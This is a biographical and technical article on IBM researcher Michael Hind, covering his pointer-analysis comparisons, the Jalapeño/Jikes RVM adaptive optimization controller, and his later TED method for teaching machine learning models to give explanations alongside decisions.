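# Michael Hind: from compiler research to trustworthy AI at IBM

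## Training, teaching and pointer analysis, 1989 to 2001

Michael Hind is a computer scientist at IBM Research. He worked for about 25 years on software that translates and runs other programs, then turned to the fairness, explanation and documentation of artificial intelligence. He is a Distinguished Research Staff Member, a senior technical post, and his IBM biography, *Michael Hind*, lists his current focus as AI governance and transparency.

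The dates up to 2007 in this outline come from a 2016 profile by SIGPLAN, the programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery. The last date comes from *Michael Hind*, his publication list in the computer science bibliography dblp.

- 1991: doctorate, New York University
- 1991–1993: postdoctoral researcher at IBM Research
- 1992–1998: assistant and then associate professor at the State University of New York (SUNY) at New Paltz, with various positions at IBM Research alongside
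- 1998: Research Staff Member at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center, on the Java project Jalapeño
- 2000: manager of the Dynamic Optimization Group
- 2007: senior manager of the Programming Technologies Department
- 2018: first papers on trust in AI systems

Most of Hind's work before 2018 concerns compilers. A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes in a language such as C, into instructions a machine can run. A good compiler also improves the program, for instance by computing a value once instead of a thousand times, or by deleting code that can never run. Such changes are safe only if the compiler can establish that the value is the same each time, or that no path leads to the deleted code. Program analysis discovers facts like these automatically. Static analysis examines the program's text, and dynamic analysis uses information collected while the program runs.

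Here, a virtual machine is software that runs programs delivered in a portable instruction format. A Java developer, for example, compiles a program once into a format called bytecode, and a virtual machine on each kind of computer executes it, often compiling parts of it further while the program runs.

### Parallel programs, Ada and New Paltz

Hind's earliest listed paper addresses a problem that multiprocessor computers had made pressing in the 1980s. Most existing programs ran one step at a time, and the steps that could run together had to be identified. *Automatic Generation of DAG Parallelism* (Cytron, Hind and Hsieh, 1989) uses the compiler to identify them. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is in this case a diagram of a program's parts with an arrow from each part to those that must wait for it, and no circular chains of arrows. Parts with no path of arrows between them can run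 at the same time. Girkar and Polychronopoulos, who worked on the same problem, describe the approach as using control dependences to specify functional parallelism, which means running different pieces of code at the same time rather than many copies of one loop body. One statement is control-dependent on another if the outcome of the second, typically a test, decides whether the first runs.

A separate difficulty arises when two pieces of code use the same variable. Michael Burke, Ron Cytron, Jeanne Ferrante and Wilson Hsieh addressed this in a companion paper, *Automatic Generation of Nested Fork Join Parallelism* (1989), which Hind did not co-write. Their algorithm could keep the two pieces in sequence, which is safe but gives up parallelism. Where it was worthwhile, the algorithm instead gave each process a private copy of the variable, so neither could interfere with the other.

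For his doctoral thesis at New York University, Hind turned from whole programs to loops, and to Ada, a language with built-in concurrency in which programmers express concurrent work as "tasks". If the iterations of a loop are independent, a compiler could in principle make each one a task. But a task carries a good deal of context and takes time to start, and this overhead can easily exceed the work in one iteration. In *Efficient loop-level parallelism in Ada*, Hind and Schonberg (1991) argued that the task was the wrong unit for this purpose and proposed lighter "minitasks", which a compiler and runtime system aware of them could optimize. Researchers adapting Ada to many-core processors later noted that the paper had already raised the issue of the overheads they were discussing.

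Hind then took a postdoctoral post at IBM, where he worked on PTRAN, a project to parallelize Fortran programs automatically, and on other work. SIGPLAN dates his teaching post at New Paltz from 1992 to 1998, which overlaps the postdoc by about a year. A conference biography, O'Reilly's *Michael Hind* (2019), says he spent seven years there, which fits SIGPLAN's dates if one counts both 1992 and 1998.

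In the mid-1990s Hind was still working with IBM researchers, including Michael Burke, Paul Carini and Jong-Deok Choi. With them he published a pointer analysis in 1994 and a long journal article on the subject in 1999. At New Paltz he built a research compiler, NPIC (the New Paltz Interprocedural Compiler). Anthony Pioli, who wrote his master's thesis there on pointers and constant propagation, worked with him on the experiments described below.

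### What a pointer may point to

A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address. In C, `&x` means the address of `x`, and `*p` means whatever `p` points to; using `*p` is called dereferencing the pointer. Lhoták's *A Tour of Pointer Analysis* uses a four-statement program to show why a compiler needs information about pointers. The program sets `a = 1`, then `b = 2`, then `*x = 4`, then `c = a + b`. The compiler could replace the sum with 3 if the third statement weren't there. Because of that statement, `c` is 6 if `x` points to `a`, 5 if `x` points to `b`, and 3 if it points to neither. Without information about what `x` points to, the compiler has to leave the addition in place.

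Pointer analysis estimates the set of memory locations each pointer may refer to, called its points-to set. No algorithm can compute the exact sets for every program. The problem remains NP-hard (in practice, intractable at scale) even after the usual simplifications, according to *Pointer Analysis* (Hardekopf, 2009), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin with Hind on the committee. Practical analyses therefore overestimate the sets, which may include locations the pointer never refers to but must not omit any that it does. An analysis that produces smaller sets is more precise.

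Much of the argument in these years was about whether an analysis should respect the order of statements. Take this fragment:

```
p = &x;
*p = 1;
p = &y;
*p = 2;
```

A flow-sensitive analysis follows the order of the statements and computes a separate answer for each point in the program. It finds that `p` points only to `x` at the first dereference and only to `y` at the second, so the compiler can conclude that `x` ends up as 1 and `y` as 2. A flow-insensitive analysis assumes the four statements might run in any order, any number of times. It computes one answer for `p`, the set {`x`, `y`}, and uses it at both dereferences. That set includes every possible target, but the compiler can no longer tell which variable received which value. In exchange, the analysis stores one solution instead of one for every point.

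Context-sensitivity is an independent choice. A context-sensitive analysis keeps separate calls of the same procedure apart, while a context-insensitive one merges them.

Flow-insensitive analyses differ among themselves too. Lars Ole Andersen's method, from a 1994 thesis at the University of Copenhagen, turns each assignment into a constraint on points-to sets. With pts(`a`) for the points-to set of `a`, Hardekopf gives the rules as follows:

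| Statement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| `a = &b` | pts(`a`) contains `b` |
| `a = b` | pts(`a`) ⊇ pts(`b`) |
| `a = *b` | pts(`a`) ⊇ pts(`v`) for every `v` in pts(`b`) |
| `*a = b` | pts(`v`) ⊇ pts(`b`) for every `v` in pts(`a`) |

The analysis computes the smallest sets that satisfy all the constraints. The rules for `a = *b` and `*a = b` impose constraints that depend on those sets, so the analysis has to solve the current constraints, add any that follow from the new results, and repeat until nothing changes. Bjarne Steensgaard's method avoids this repetition by merging any two objects that the same pointer may refer to and treating them as one. It needs a single pass and almost linear time, but it loses distinctions that Andersen's method keeps.

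### Five algorithms on the same 23 programs

By the late 1990s, researchers had published many pointer analysis algorithms, but implementers had little basis for choosing among them because the researchers had used different programs, systems and metrics to evaluate them. Hind and Pioli (*Which Pointer Analysis Should I Use?*, 2000) implemented five of the algorithms in NPIC and held everything else constant. All five ignored calling context, named each block of dynamically allocated memory by the statement that created it, and treated a structure with several fields as one object.

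The paper illustrates the five with a small program in which `main` allocates an object and stores its address in a pointer `p`, calls two other functions, allocates a second object for `p`, and then reads `*p`. The correct result is that `p` points only to the second object at that read.

- Address-taken, a method common in production compilers, keeps a single list of every object whose address the program stores anywhere, and assumes that any pointer may refer to any of them. It reports seven objects.
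- Steensgaard's method reports four, because one of the functions receives the address of `p` in one call and of another pointer, `q`, in another, and the method merges the two.
- Andersen's keeps `p` and `q` apart and reports three.
- The method of Burke, Carini, Choi and Hind keeps one solution per function, which lets it discard a local variable of a function that is no longer running. It reports two.
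- Choi, Burke and Carini's flow-sensitive method keeps solutions before and after each statement and finds the one correct object.

Hind was thus testing an algorithm he had helped to design, along with a flow-sensitive one by the same colleagues.

Hind and Pioli tested the analyses on 23 C programs, between 227 and 29,637 lines long, from other researchers and the SPEC benchmark suites. They measured precision directly, as the average number of objects that a read or write through a pointer might access. They also recorded each analysis's time and peak memory on a 333 MHz IBM workstation. The table gives time and memory as ratios to those of the address-taken method; "total" includes the later analyses that use the pointer information.

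| Algorithm | Objects per write | Objects per read | Pointer analysis time | Pointer analysis memory | Total time | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address-taken | 30.26 | 30.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Steensgaard | 4.03 | 4.87 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Andersen | 2.06 | 2.35 | 29.60 | 8.52 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Burke et al. | 2.06 | 2.35 | 32.92 | 3.15 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Choi et al. (flow-sensitive) | 2.02 | 2.29 | 79.49 | 12.19 | 1.09 | 0.87 |

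Most of the gain comes from the step that takes the least computation, from address-taken to Steensgaard. Andersen's method then halves the sets, though much of that average drop comes from one program, the Go player `099.go`, where the count per write falls from 42.68 to 13.64. Burke and colleagues' extra filtering, which helped in the small example, made no difference to precision on any of the 23 programs. Flow-sensitivity improved the count for writes in only five of them.

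Points-to sets matter as input to other analyses, so the study also fed each result to several "client" analyses that compilers and programming tools rely on. Live variable analysis, for example, finds the variables a program may still read after a given point. The average number of live variables per point was 34.24 with address-taken information, 20.13 with Steensgaard's, 18.36 with Andersen's and 18.30 with the flow-sensitive method. For other clients, the gains leveled off even sooner. Constant propagation, which looks for expressions that always have the same value, found on average 7.8 constants with address-taken, 10.6 with Steensgaard's and 10.7 with all three of the more precise methods. It also looks for code that can never run, and the average number of program points it found rose from 3.2 with address-taken to 25.3 with Steensgaard's. Nearly all of that increase came from one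 program, `flex`, where the number rose from 16 to 502, so the average is a poor measure of a typical program.

The flow-sensitive analysis took about 80 times as long as address-taken, but the total time, including the clients, was only 9% higher. More precise pointer information gives the clients less to process, so they ran faster. With Steensgaard's, Andersen's and Burke and colleagues' methods, the time saved in the clients more than offset the time spent on pointer analysis.

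Hind and Pioli advised implementers always to prefer Steensgaard's method to address-taken analysis, because it is far more precise and adds no appreciable overhead. Andersen's method and that of Burke and colleagues are modestly more precise still, and the extra work they require is typically offset by savings in the analyses that use their results. Flow-sensitive analysis, in the form tested, did not seem justified.

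These results come from mostly small programs. Ten of the 23 had fewer than a thousand lines, and only one had more than eight thousand. The authors also warned that efficiency depends heavily on implementation, and pointed to work that had sped up Andersen's method by orders of magnitude without losing precision. The clients they tested were mostly of the kind found in optimizing compilers, where other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Estimating the Impact of Scalable Pointer Analysis on Optimization*, from 2001, found flow-insensitive analyses accurate on at least 95% of weighted alias queries, the questions a compiler asks about whether two expressions may refer to the same memory. Adding context-sensitivity did not reduce the number of aliases found.

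A journal version of the comparison appeared in 2001 and covered six algorithms, according to the abstract on Hind's IBM publication page. The added algorithm is flow-insensitive but uses some precomputed flow-sensitive information. The conference paper had omitted such a variant of Burke and colleagues' method because it had never been more precise than the original.

### "Haven't we solved this problem yet?"

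That question is the subtitle of a paper Hind wrote alone for a workshop on program analysis tools. *Pointer analysis* (Hind, 2001) counted more than 75 papers and nine doctoral theses in the field over 21 years. Hind answered that important problems remained open, partly because of how researchers posed them. No pointer analysis is best in general, because the right balance between precision and efficiency depends on the tool that uses it. A compiler that runs many times a day needs speed and, according to evidence from the previous year, gains little from the last increment of precision. A tool that searches for errors overnight may need precision more than speed.

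The other problem was measurement, because the average size of a points-to set depends on how an analysis names memory. If an analysis treats all dynamically allocated memory as one object, every pointer into that memory has exactly one target, so the crudest possible model gets a perfect score. Hind and Pioli had warned of this in a footnote in 2000. It is a good reason to also report the effects on client analyses, as they had done.

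Later work made the clearest progress on the open problem of scale. When Hardekopf wrote in 2009, the best flow-insensitive analyses could handle about a million lines of code, but flow-sensitive ones could handle only tens of thousands. Hardekopf's dissertation addressed both kinds of analysis. For Andersen's method, it represents the constraints as a graph whose arrows carry points-to sets from one variable to another. Variables on a loop of arrows must all end up with the same set, so the algorithm can collapse them into one. New ways to find these loops quickly, along with other shortcuts, made the analysis more than four times faster and cut its memory use to a seventh.

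Hardekopf proposed running a faster, flow-insensitive analysis before the flow-sensitive one. The first analysis shows roughly which statements can affect which pointers, so the flow-sensitive analysis can send information only where something may use it, instead of through every statement in between. The new algorithms were almost 200 times faster than earlier ones and handled millions of lines of code. GCC and LLVM, two widely used compiler systems, adopted some of the dissertation's algorithms.

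This answers much of Hind and Pioli's objection to the time and memory that flow-sensitive analysis requires, but it does not contradict their finding that the clients they tested gained little from it. Hardekopf considered a wider set of uses, including security analysis and error-checking, where the trade-off may well be different. The dissertation also presented a formal framework for describing what each analysis approximates, so that researchers could compare precision without relying only on benchmark averages.

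Hind returned to the assumption, shared by all the C experiments, that the whole program is available before the analysis starts. This assumption fails for Java because a running program can load new classes at any time. According to dblp, Hind worked on this problem between 2004 and 2007 with Martin Hirzel and Amer Diwan, joined by Daniel von Dincklage on a later paper. Their version of Andersen's analysis runs inside the virtual machine and generates new constraints when the program executes a method for the first time. When an optimization needs points-to sets, the analysis solves the constraints starting from the previous solution, which takes less computation than starting over.

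## Jalapeño and Jikes RVM: a Java virtual machine that optimizes as it runs

Sun Microsystems introduced Java in May 1995, and some of the features that made the language attractive also made it hard to run fast. A C compiler can take as long as it needs to optimize a program before anyone uses it, but Java programs are distributed as portable bytecode, so the virtual machine has to do most of the optimization while the program runs, and compiling adds to the running time. In *A Survey of Adaptive Optimization in Virtual Machines*, Arnold, Fink and colleagues (2003) name two further obstacles. A Java program can load new classes as it runs, which rules out many optimizations that depend on seeing the whole program, a problem Hind also met in pointer analysis. The virtual machine also provides services such as security checks and automatic memory management, which take time too.

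In November 1997 a small group at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center began the Jalapeño project. *The Jikes Research Virtual Machine project* (Alpern, Augart and colleagues, 2005), a history written by Hind and others who built the system, describes the aim as a flexible testbed for virtual machine techniques. Jalapeño was not part of any IBM product and did not have to meet a product's quality requirements. The team wrote most of it in Java, although Java programs normally need a virtual machine to run. Jalapeño therefore starts from a file that holds a compiled snapshot of an initial virtual machine. It then runs on itself, and its compiler can improve the virtual machine's own code along with the user's program.

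During 1998 the project grew into two groups. One worked on core functions such as threads and memory management, and the other worked on the optimizing compiler and the adaptive optimization system. Hind joined that year and managed the Dynamic Optimization Group from 2000. At its peak the project had about 15 full-time employees, plus many academic visitors and doctoral students.

### Which methods deserve the better compiler

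Jalapeño has two compilers. The baseline compiler translates bytecode into machine instructions quickly and makes little attempt to improve them. According to the Jikes RVM user guide, *Adaptive Optimization System*, this code runs only somewhat faster than it would in an interpreter, which executes bytecode one instruction at a time. The optimizing compiler takes longer and has several levels of optimization. In the 2000 version, the lowest level made quick improvements, such as computing constants in advance and removing unreachable code. The middle level added inlining, which replaces a call to a method (Java's term for a procedure) with a copy of the method's body. The highest level added flow-sensitive optimizations.

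Most programs spend most of their time in a small fraction of their code. A virtual machine can therefore compile everything quickly at first and recompile only the busy methods. Gilbert Hansen built such a system for Fortran in 1974, and several later systems took the same approach. Many counted how often the program called each method and recompiled a method when its count passed a fixed threshold. Developers found these thresholds by laborious trial and error. Hansen had already complained about this, writing that "a more theoretical basis for determining them must be developed".

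*Adaptive optimization in the Jalapeño JVM* replaced the counters with sampling and the fixed threshold with an estimate of costs and benefits. Matthew Arnold, Stephen Fink, David Grove, Hind and Peter Sweeney wrote the paper, which they presented in 2000 at OOPSLA, a conference on object-oriented programming. The same five also wrote the 2003 survey.

### From a sample to new machine code

The same five applied for a patent in November 2000. *System and method for adaptively optimizing program execution by sampling* (Arnold, Fink and colleagues, 2005) describes the mechanism in detail. Both compilers insert "yield points" into the code they produce, at the start of each method and wherever a loop goes back for another pass. At a yield point, the running thread checks a single bit to see whether it should give up the processor to another thread. A timer sets this bit at regular intervals.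 When a thread next reaches a yield point and finds the bit set, the system also records which method was running. A sample taken in a loop counts toward the method that contains the loop, while one taken at the start of a method is split equally between that method and its caller.

Jalapeño already needed yield points to switch between threads, so it could use them to collect samples with little overhead. A call counter adds work to every call. Earlier systems also removed the counter from a method's final optimized version, so they could no longer select that method for further recompilation. Sampling still works on optimized code. However, the timer never interrupts two runs at exactly the same points, so the same program may receive different optimizations each time, which makes faults in the virtual machine harder to reproduce.

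The code that records samples must be fast, and it is very limited in what it can do. Code that monitors the memory allocator, for example, must not allocate memory itself. The system therefore leaves the analysis to separate threads called organizers. Once enough samples have accumulated, the hot methods organizer calculates each method's share of them and queues every method above a threshold, unless it is already at the highest optimization level. Another organizer periodically reduces the old counts so that recent behavior carries more weight.

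The controller, also a separate thread, takes methods from this queue and decides whether to recompile each one, and at what level. If it keeps finding methods to recompile, it makes the batches of samples smaller so that it can react sooner, and if it keeps choosing not to recompile, it makes them larger. For each method it selects, it puts a compilation plan in a second queue. A compilation thread takes the plan, runs the optimizing compiler and installs the new code for later calls to the method. The program can keep running meanwhile, and on a machine with a spare processor the recompilation need not slow it down much.

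The samples also help the system decide how to compile a method. When the system takes a sample at the start of a method, it can record which call led there. The optimizing compiler uses these records to estimate which calls are most frequent and choose which to inline. If a frequent call is found in a method that has already been optimized, the controller evaluates whether to recompile that method at the same level, using an estimated "boost" to account for the benefit of inlining the call.

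### The controller's rule

For each method, the controller estimates three quantities:

- T, the time the program will spend in the method from now on if nothing changes
- C, the time it would take to recompile the method at a given level
- s, how many times faster the method would run at that level than it does now

With recompilation, the total is then C + T/s. The controller picks the level with the smallest total and recompiles only if that total is less than T. The source code of Jikes RVM, as the system became known, starts with "do nothing" as the best option and replaces it only when it finds a smaller total.

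The estimates of C and s come from measurements the developers made in advance. C grows in proportion to the size of the method, and each level has one fixed speedup for all methods. T is harder to estimate because nobody can know in general how long a program will keep running. The controller assumes that the program is halfway through, so after 5 seconds it predicts 5 more. In the 2000 version, the controller divides this future time among the methods according to their share of recent samples. A method with 10% of the samples in a program that has run for 10 seconds gets a T of 1 second. Later versions set T to the time the program has already spent in the method. The 2003 survey states the assumption as a method executing for "twice as long" as it has so far, which means twice as long in total.

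To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose recompiling a method at level 1 takes 0.1 seconds and makes it 4 times faster, while level 2 takes 0.5 seconds and makes it 5 times faster.

| Option | Total if T = 2 s | Total if T = 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the method alone | 2 s | 0.1 s |
| Level 1 | 0.1 + 2/4 = 0.6 s | 0.1 + 0.1/4 = 0.125 s |
| Level 2 | 0.5 + 2/5 = 0.9 s | 0.5 + 0.1/5 = 0.52 s |

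Level 1 is the best choice when T is 2 seconds, but neither level is worthwhile when T is 0.1 seconds. Level 1 becomes worthwhile when T passes about 0.13 seconds, so a controller that samples frequently would act long before T reached 2 seconds. Starting from unoptimized code, level 2 is the best choice only when T is more than 8 seconds.

After a recompilation, the later system rescales the method's samples as if the new code had been in use from the start. In the example, 2 seconds in the old code become 0.5 seconds at level 1. Level 2 is only 1.25 times faster than level 1, so the controller will not recompile the method at level 2 until the rescaled time passes 2.5 seconds. A method can therefore move up through the levels only if the program keeps spending time in it.

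The experiments in the OOPSLA paper showed that the sampling had low overhead and that adaptive recompilation could improve performance while a program was starting up and after it had settled into a steady pattern. These gains did not depend on using the samples to guide inlining, which the team evaluated separately. Later work on the data structures and tuning reduced the adaptive system's overhead a hundredfold. Examining a method then took so little time that the team dropped the filter that had passed only "hot" methods to the controller. This left fewer settings to tune and brought the system closer to the cost-benefit model.

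### When the future does not resemble the past

The halfway assumption is almost always wrong. When a server that will run for weeks has run for 5 seconds, the controller estimates that it has 5 seconds left, so it holds back optimizations that would clearly save more time than they take. This error corrects itself as the running time grows. The opposite error occurs when a program stops just after the controller has recompiled a method, which wastes the compilation time.

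That loss is limited, however, because the rule allows recompilation only if C + T/s is less than T, so C must be less than T. In the later version, T is the time already spent in the method, so a single recompilation can never waste more time than that, provided the estimate of C is right. The same reasoning appears in the "ski-rental problem", in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last must choose between renting and buying. A skier who rents until the fees equal the purchase price, and then buys, will never pay more than twice the best possible amount. The survey points out that a recompilation strategy by Plezbert and Cytron is exactly this one and has the same guarantee. Jikes RVM's rule has a similar basis, but it also depends on the accuracy of its estimates of C and s. A single speedup for each level cannot be right for every method, because some methods gain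 far more from optimization than others.

A program's behavior can also change as it runs. Suppose a program has run for 100 seconds, and a method has taken up half of the last 20 seconds and none of the time before. The later version gives this method a T of 10 seconds. The 2000 version gives more weight to recent samples and could put T as high as 50 seconds, which is a better estimate if the new activity continues but a worse one if it is a short burst. Neither version checks for a change of phase. The survey describes such checks as unnecessary for choosing which methods to recompile, since newly busy methods show up in the samples anyway. It leaves open whether a virtual machine could usefully revise earlier decisions, such as which calls to inline, when a program enters a new phase.

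The estimate can also overstate the benefit even when it predicts the running time correctly. If a program calls a method once and then spends an hour in one of its loops, the method collects many samples, but the new code takes effect only at the next call, which may never come. Jikes RVM later gained on-stack replacement, a technique from earlier systems that switches a method to its optimized version while it is still running.

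### From internal prototype to open source

The Jalapeño researchers didn't expect others to use their system. Much of the early code was throwaway work written under pressure from paper deadlines, and some of it was still there in 2005. At first the project had no regular testing, little documentation and no shared way to track bugs. By 1999 nearly 20 people were changing the code and increasingly breaking each other's work. That summer the team began running automated tests every night. Later, one member each week served as "night sanity guru" and worked out what had gone wrong.

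Published papers on the system led university researchers to ask for it, starting with a group at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst. IBM first released the system to six universities on January 23, 2001, and 16 had signed licenses by mid-October. But each university needed its own version of the license, which typically took one to two months to approve, and professors could not simply have students download the system for a course.

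An open-source release would remove these obstacles, but IBM would have to give away research that had cost it more than $10 million and pay for further maintenance. Alpern and colleagues explain that IBM already had two commercial Java virtual machines, so Jalapeño was not a vital asset, and that research managers saw more value in influencing the field. The team also had to adapt both compilers to Intel-type processors, which far more researchers used than the PowerPC machines Jalapeño had been built for. The adapted system eventually reached 95% of the performance of IBM's production virtual machine.

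About three weeks before the release, the team learned that another company claimed trademark rights in the name "Jalapeño". They renamed the virtual machine the Jikes Research Virtual Machine, or Jikes RVM, after Jikes, an existing IBM compiler that shared no code with it. IBM released it as open source on October 15, 2001. Years later, IBM also open-sourced the AI toolkits that Hind worked on.

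When it was released, Jikes RVM still depended on proprietary Java libraries, which the project replaced with free ones in April 2003. Building its starting file also required a proprietary virtual machine, which put off developers committed to free software. By April 2004 a free virtual machine, Kaffe, could build a version of the file that used only the baseline compiler, but the build took about six times as long.

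Outside researchers gradually did more of the work. In a little over two years, 26 people made 35 substantial contributions, and by November 2004 five of the 11 core team members came from outside IBM. The most productive collaboration, between IBM and researchers at the Australian National University and the University of Texas, produced MMTk, a toolkit for automatic memory management. It let researchers compare the major methods of memory management in one system, much as Hind and Pioli had compared pointer analyses.

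The builders had hoped that a shared system would lead researchers to publish the code behind their results, so that others could reproduce and improve on them, but most researchers kept their modified versions private. The license required them to share source code only if they distributed the software, and publishing a paper about it did not count as distribution. Alpern and colleagues suspected that researchers withheld their code mainly because the committees that select papers and grant tenure gave no explicit credit for releasing software.

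### Later research and two awards

In March 2005 Hind gave a keynote at CGO, a conference on code generation and optimization. The slides, *Virtual Machine Learning* (2005), divide past gains in computer performance among faster processors, better hardware design and better software. Hind expected processor speeds to rise more slowly and argued that software would have to make up the difference.

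*Using HPM-Sampling to Drive Dynamic Compilation* (Buytaert, Georges and colleagues, 2007) compared several ways of finding methods to recompile and reported weaknesses in the existing ones. Hind and Arnold co-wrote it with researchers from Ghent University in Belgium. HPM stands for hardware performance monitors, which are processor counters that record events such as memory delays. The 2003 survey had found only one published virtual machine that used them to guide optimization, and suggested that their complexity put developers off.

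In 2010 the adaptive optimization paper won the award for the most influential paper of OOPSLA 2000. In its *Most Influential OOPSLA Paper Award* citation, SIGPLAN places the paper in a line of research that includes the earlier Self and HotSpot systems. It identifies continuous sampling of both optimized and unoptimized code as the new element, and calls the paper "a primary reference" for the basic ingredients of adaptive optimization. The previous year's award went to a 1999 paper on writing Jalapeño in Java, which Hind did not co-write.

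Jikes RVM received SIGPLAN's software award in 2012. In the citation, published in *Programming Languages Software Award*, SIGPLAN highlights the system's innovations in adaptive optimization and memory management, and says its modular design made it easier for researchers to share and compare their work. The nomination lists 32 contributors, including Hind and all four co-authors of the OOPSLA paper, though more than twice as many people had worked on the project. By November 2004, the builders had counted 96 papers based on the system and more than 60 universities using it for research. The 2012 citation gives figures of more than 200 papers, at least 40 dissertations and research at almost 100 universities.

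## From research manager to trusted AI: the fairness and explanation toolkits

Hind became Senior Manager of Programming Technologies in 2007 and soon stopped publishing research papers. dblp lists six for 2006 and 2007, but for 2008 to 2015 it lists only a three-page article, two volumes of proceedings he co-edited and two annual reports for SIGPLAN's newsletter. According to O'Reilly, he led departments of dozens of researchers working on programming languages, software engineering, cloud computing and tools for "cognitive systems", IBM's term at the time for AI such as its question-answering system Watson.

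Hind also edited the proceedings of the first conference on virtual execution environments (2005) with Jan Vitek. He edited those of PLDI 2009, a major programming-languages conference, with Amer Diwan, a co-author on pointer analysis for Java. He was an associate editor of *ACM TACO*, a journal on computer architecture and code optimization. By 2016 he had served on more than 30 program committees, which choose the papers for conferences. That year he and 18 other researchers published a guide to assessing empirical evaluations, a subject he had raised in 2001 when he criticized how pointer analyses were usually measured.

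SIGPLAN's 2016 profile lists Hind as a Distinguished Research Staff Member, so he earned that rank before he published on AI. It also lists him as an ACM Distinguished Scientist and mentions the two SIGPLAN awards for adaptive optimization and Jikes RVM. By 2019 he also belonged to the IBM Academy of Technology, to which colleagues had elected him, according to his IBM biography.

### The move to AI

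Hind's publication list shows a shift to AI between 2016 and 2018. In 2016 he was still publishing on programming systems, including middleware for events, transactions and analytics. He published nothing in 2017. In May 2018 two AI papers appeared, one on teaching a system to give meaningful explanations and the other on detecting melanoma in images of skin. By the end of October he had also co-written papers on fairness, on documenting AI services and on using a blockchain to verify shared computations.

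Hind's biographies give no reason for the change. Neither do the descriptions of his two-part 2021 interview on the podcast *Artificial Intelligence and You*, although the second description mentions that he talked about his experience with Watson.

Several of his new colleagues had worked on machine learning for years. Kush Varshney had joined an IBM group led by Aleksandra (Saška) Mojsilović. He told ACM in an interview that the group used machine learning to make predictions about people, such as which employees were likely to resign. Dennis Wei had helped devise a method for learning short, readable rules from data. Mojsilović, Varshney and Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy worked with Hind on both explanation and fairness, and Wei worked with him on explanation. Rachel Bellamy worked with him on both toolkits described below.

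### TED: learning the reason along with the decision

Many methods for explaining a machine learning model examine how it works or build a simpler model that imitates it. The explanations often refer to the model's input features, which may mean little to a loan applicant or a doctor. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2018) instead describes an approach modeled on how a supervisor trains a new loan officer. The supervisor shows the officer some applications, with the right decision for each and a reason such as "insufficient salary". The officer later gives the same kinds of reasons for new decisions.

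TED stands for Teaching Explanations for Decisions. Its simplest version has four steps:

1. An expert gives each training example a decision and a reason.
2. A program joins the decision and the reason into a single label.
3. An ordinary classifier, an algorithm that learns to sort cases into categories, learns to predict the joined labels.
4. When the classifier predicts a label for a new case, the program splits it back into a decision and a reason.

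The paper illustrates this with eight cancer patients and three treatments:

| Patients | Treatment | Reason | Joined label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A | 1 | A1 |
| 3, 4 | A | 2 | A2 |
| 5, 6 | B | 3 | B3 |
| 7 | B | 4 | B4 |
| 8 | C | 5 | C5 |

The classifier now has to learn five categories instead of three, but the algorithm doesn't change, so almost any existing one will work. A reason can be any concept the expert finds useful, such as "loan information is not trustworthy", even if no single input feature corresponds to it. TED can only give reasons it was trained on, which limits it but also means that a bank could list in advance every ground on which its system might refuse a loan.

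No suitable dataset with explanations existed, so the team made two. The first covers all 4,520 legal unfinished positions in tic-tac-toe. Four rules, applied in order, determine the preferred move and the reason for it: win, block, threaten, or take an empty square. Nine squares and four reasons give 36 possible labels. The second uses about 10,000 applications for home equity credit that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition. Two short rules determine whether an applicant is a good risk, with eight possible reasons.

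| Task | Decision accuracy without reasons | Decision accuracy with TED | Reason accuracy with TED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 96.5% | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| Loan repayment | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

Adding the reasons slightly improved the accuracy of the decisions. In the loan data, however, the two rules predict actual repayment with only 72% accuracy. Because TED needs decisions and reasons to agree, the team changed the repayment labels wherever they conflicted with the rules, which must have been in more than a quarter of cases. The 99% figures therefore measure how well the classifier recovered the rules, not how well it could predict repayment. Hind and colleagues acknowledged that the way they generated the data may have inflated the accuracies.

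### Does TED explain the model?

One objection to TED is that it gives the reason an expert would probably have given, which may not be the reason for the model's decision. Suppose most applicants rejected for "insufficient salary" in the training data live in one district. The classifier might learn to predict that label partly from the address, and then give a well-paid applicant from the district this plausible but false reason.

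Hind and colleagues wrote that TED "seeks to replicate the reasoning process of a human domain user" rather than probe the model's own reasoning. In their view, methods that look inside the model suit the people who build it, while TED suits the people who use its decisions. They cited European data-protection guidelines, which call for simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision and do not always require a complex explanation of the algorithm. They also cited research in which people preferred simple, coherent explanations even when other explanations were more likely.

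That is a good argument for making explanations easy to understand, but people's preference for an explanation is weak evidence that it is true. The paper also says that people affected by a decision want to know whether they were treated fairly and what they could change to get a different result. A reason that did not drive the decision can mislead them on both points. Hind and colleagues suggested that writing down reasons could expose bias, because a biased decision is harder to justify. This would help someone check the training data, but the trained model could still rely on something the experts never mentioned.

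### Testing TED under harder conditions

Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019) tried more elaborate versions of the method in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, applying them to predicting chemical odors and skin cancer. They reported that the models could reliably learn meaningful explanations, and that in some cases predictions also improved.

Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, applied the simple version to a harder task. They used the FICO data again, along with data on 9,999 employees who might leave a company. One of the three, who had 17 years of experience as a manager, wrote rules for identifying employees likely to leave, and an algorithm helped refine them into a set of 26. The reasons included "promotion lag" and "mid-career crisis". The rule for what counts as a lag varies across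 the company, but the reader sees the same concept.

The choice of algorithm mattered more than the number of possible reasons. As the number of reasons grew from 9 to more than 30 on the FICO data, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, stayed close to 100% accurate on both decisions and reasons. Two other algorithms, LightGBM and support vector machines, became unstable, and their average accuracy on reasons sometimes fell to 50%. With LightGBM, predicting reasons as well could also reduce the accuracy of the decisions by as much as 40%. TED therefore works with almost any classifier, but not equally well with all of them.

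Real experts disagree and make mistakes, so the researchers added two kinds of noise. One varied the threshold at which, for example, debt counted as "high". The other occasionally shifted a value to a neighboring level, as if someone had misread it. Accuracy fell gradually, and the random forest's score stayed close to that of an "oracle" given the original rules.

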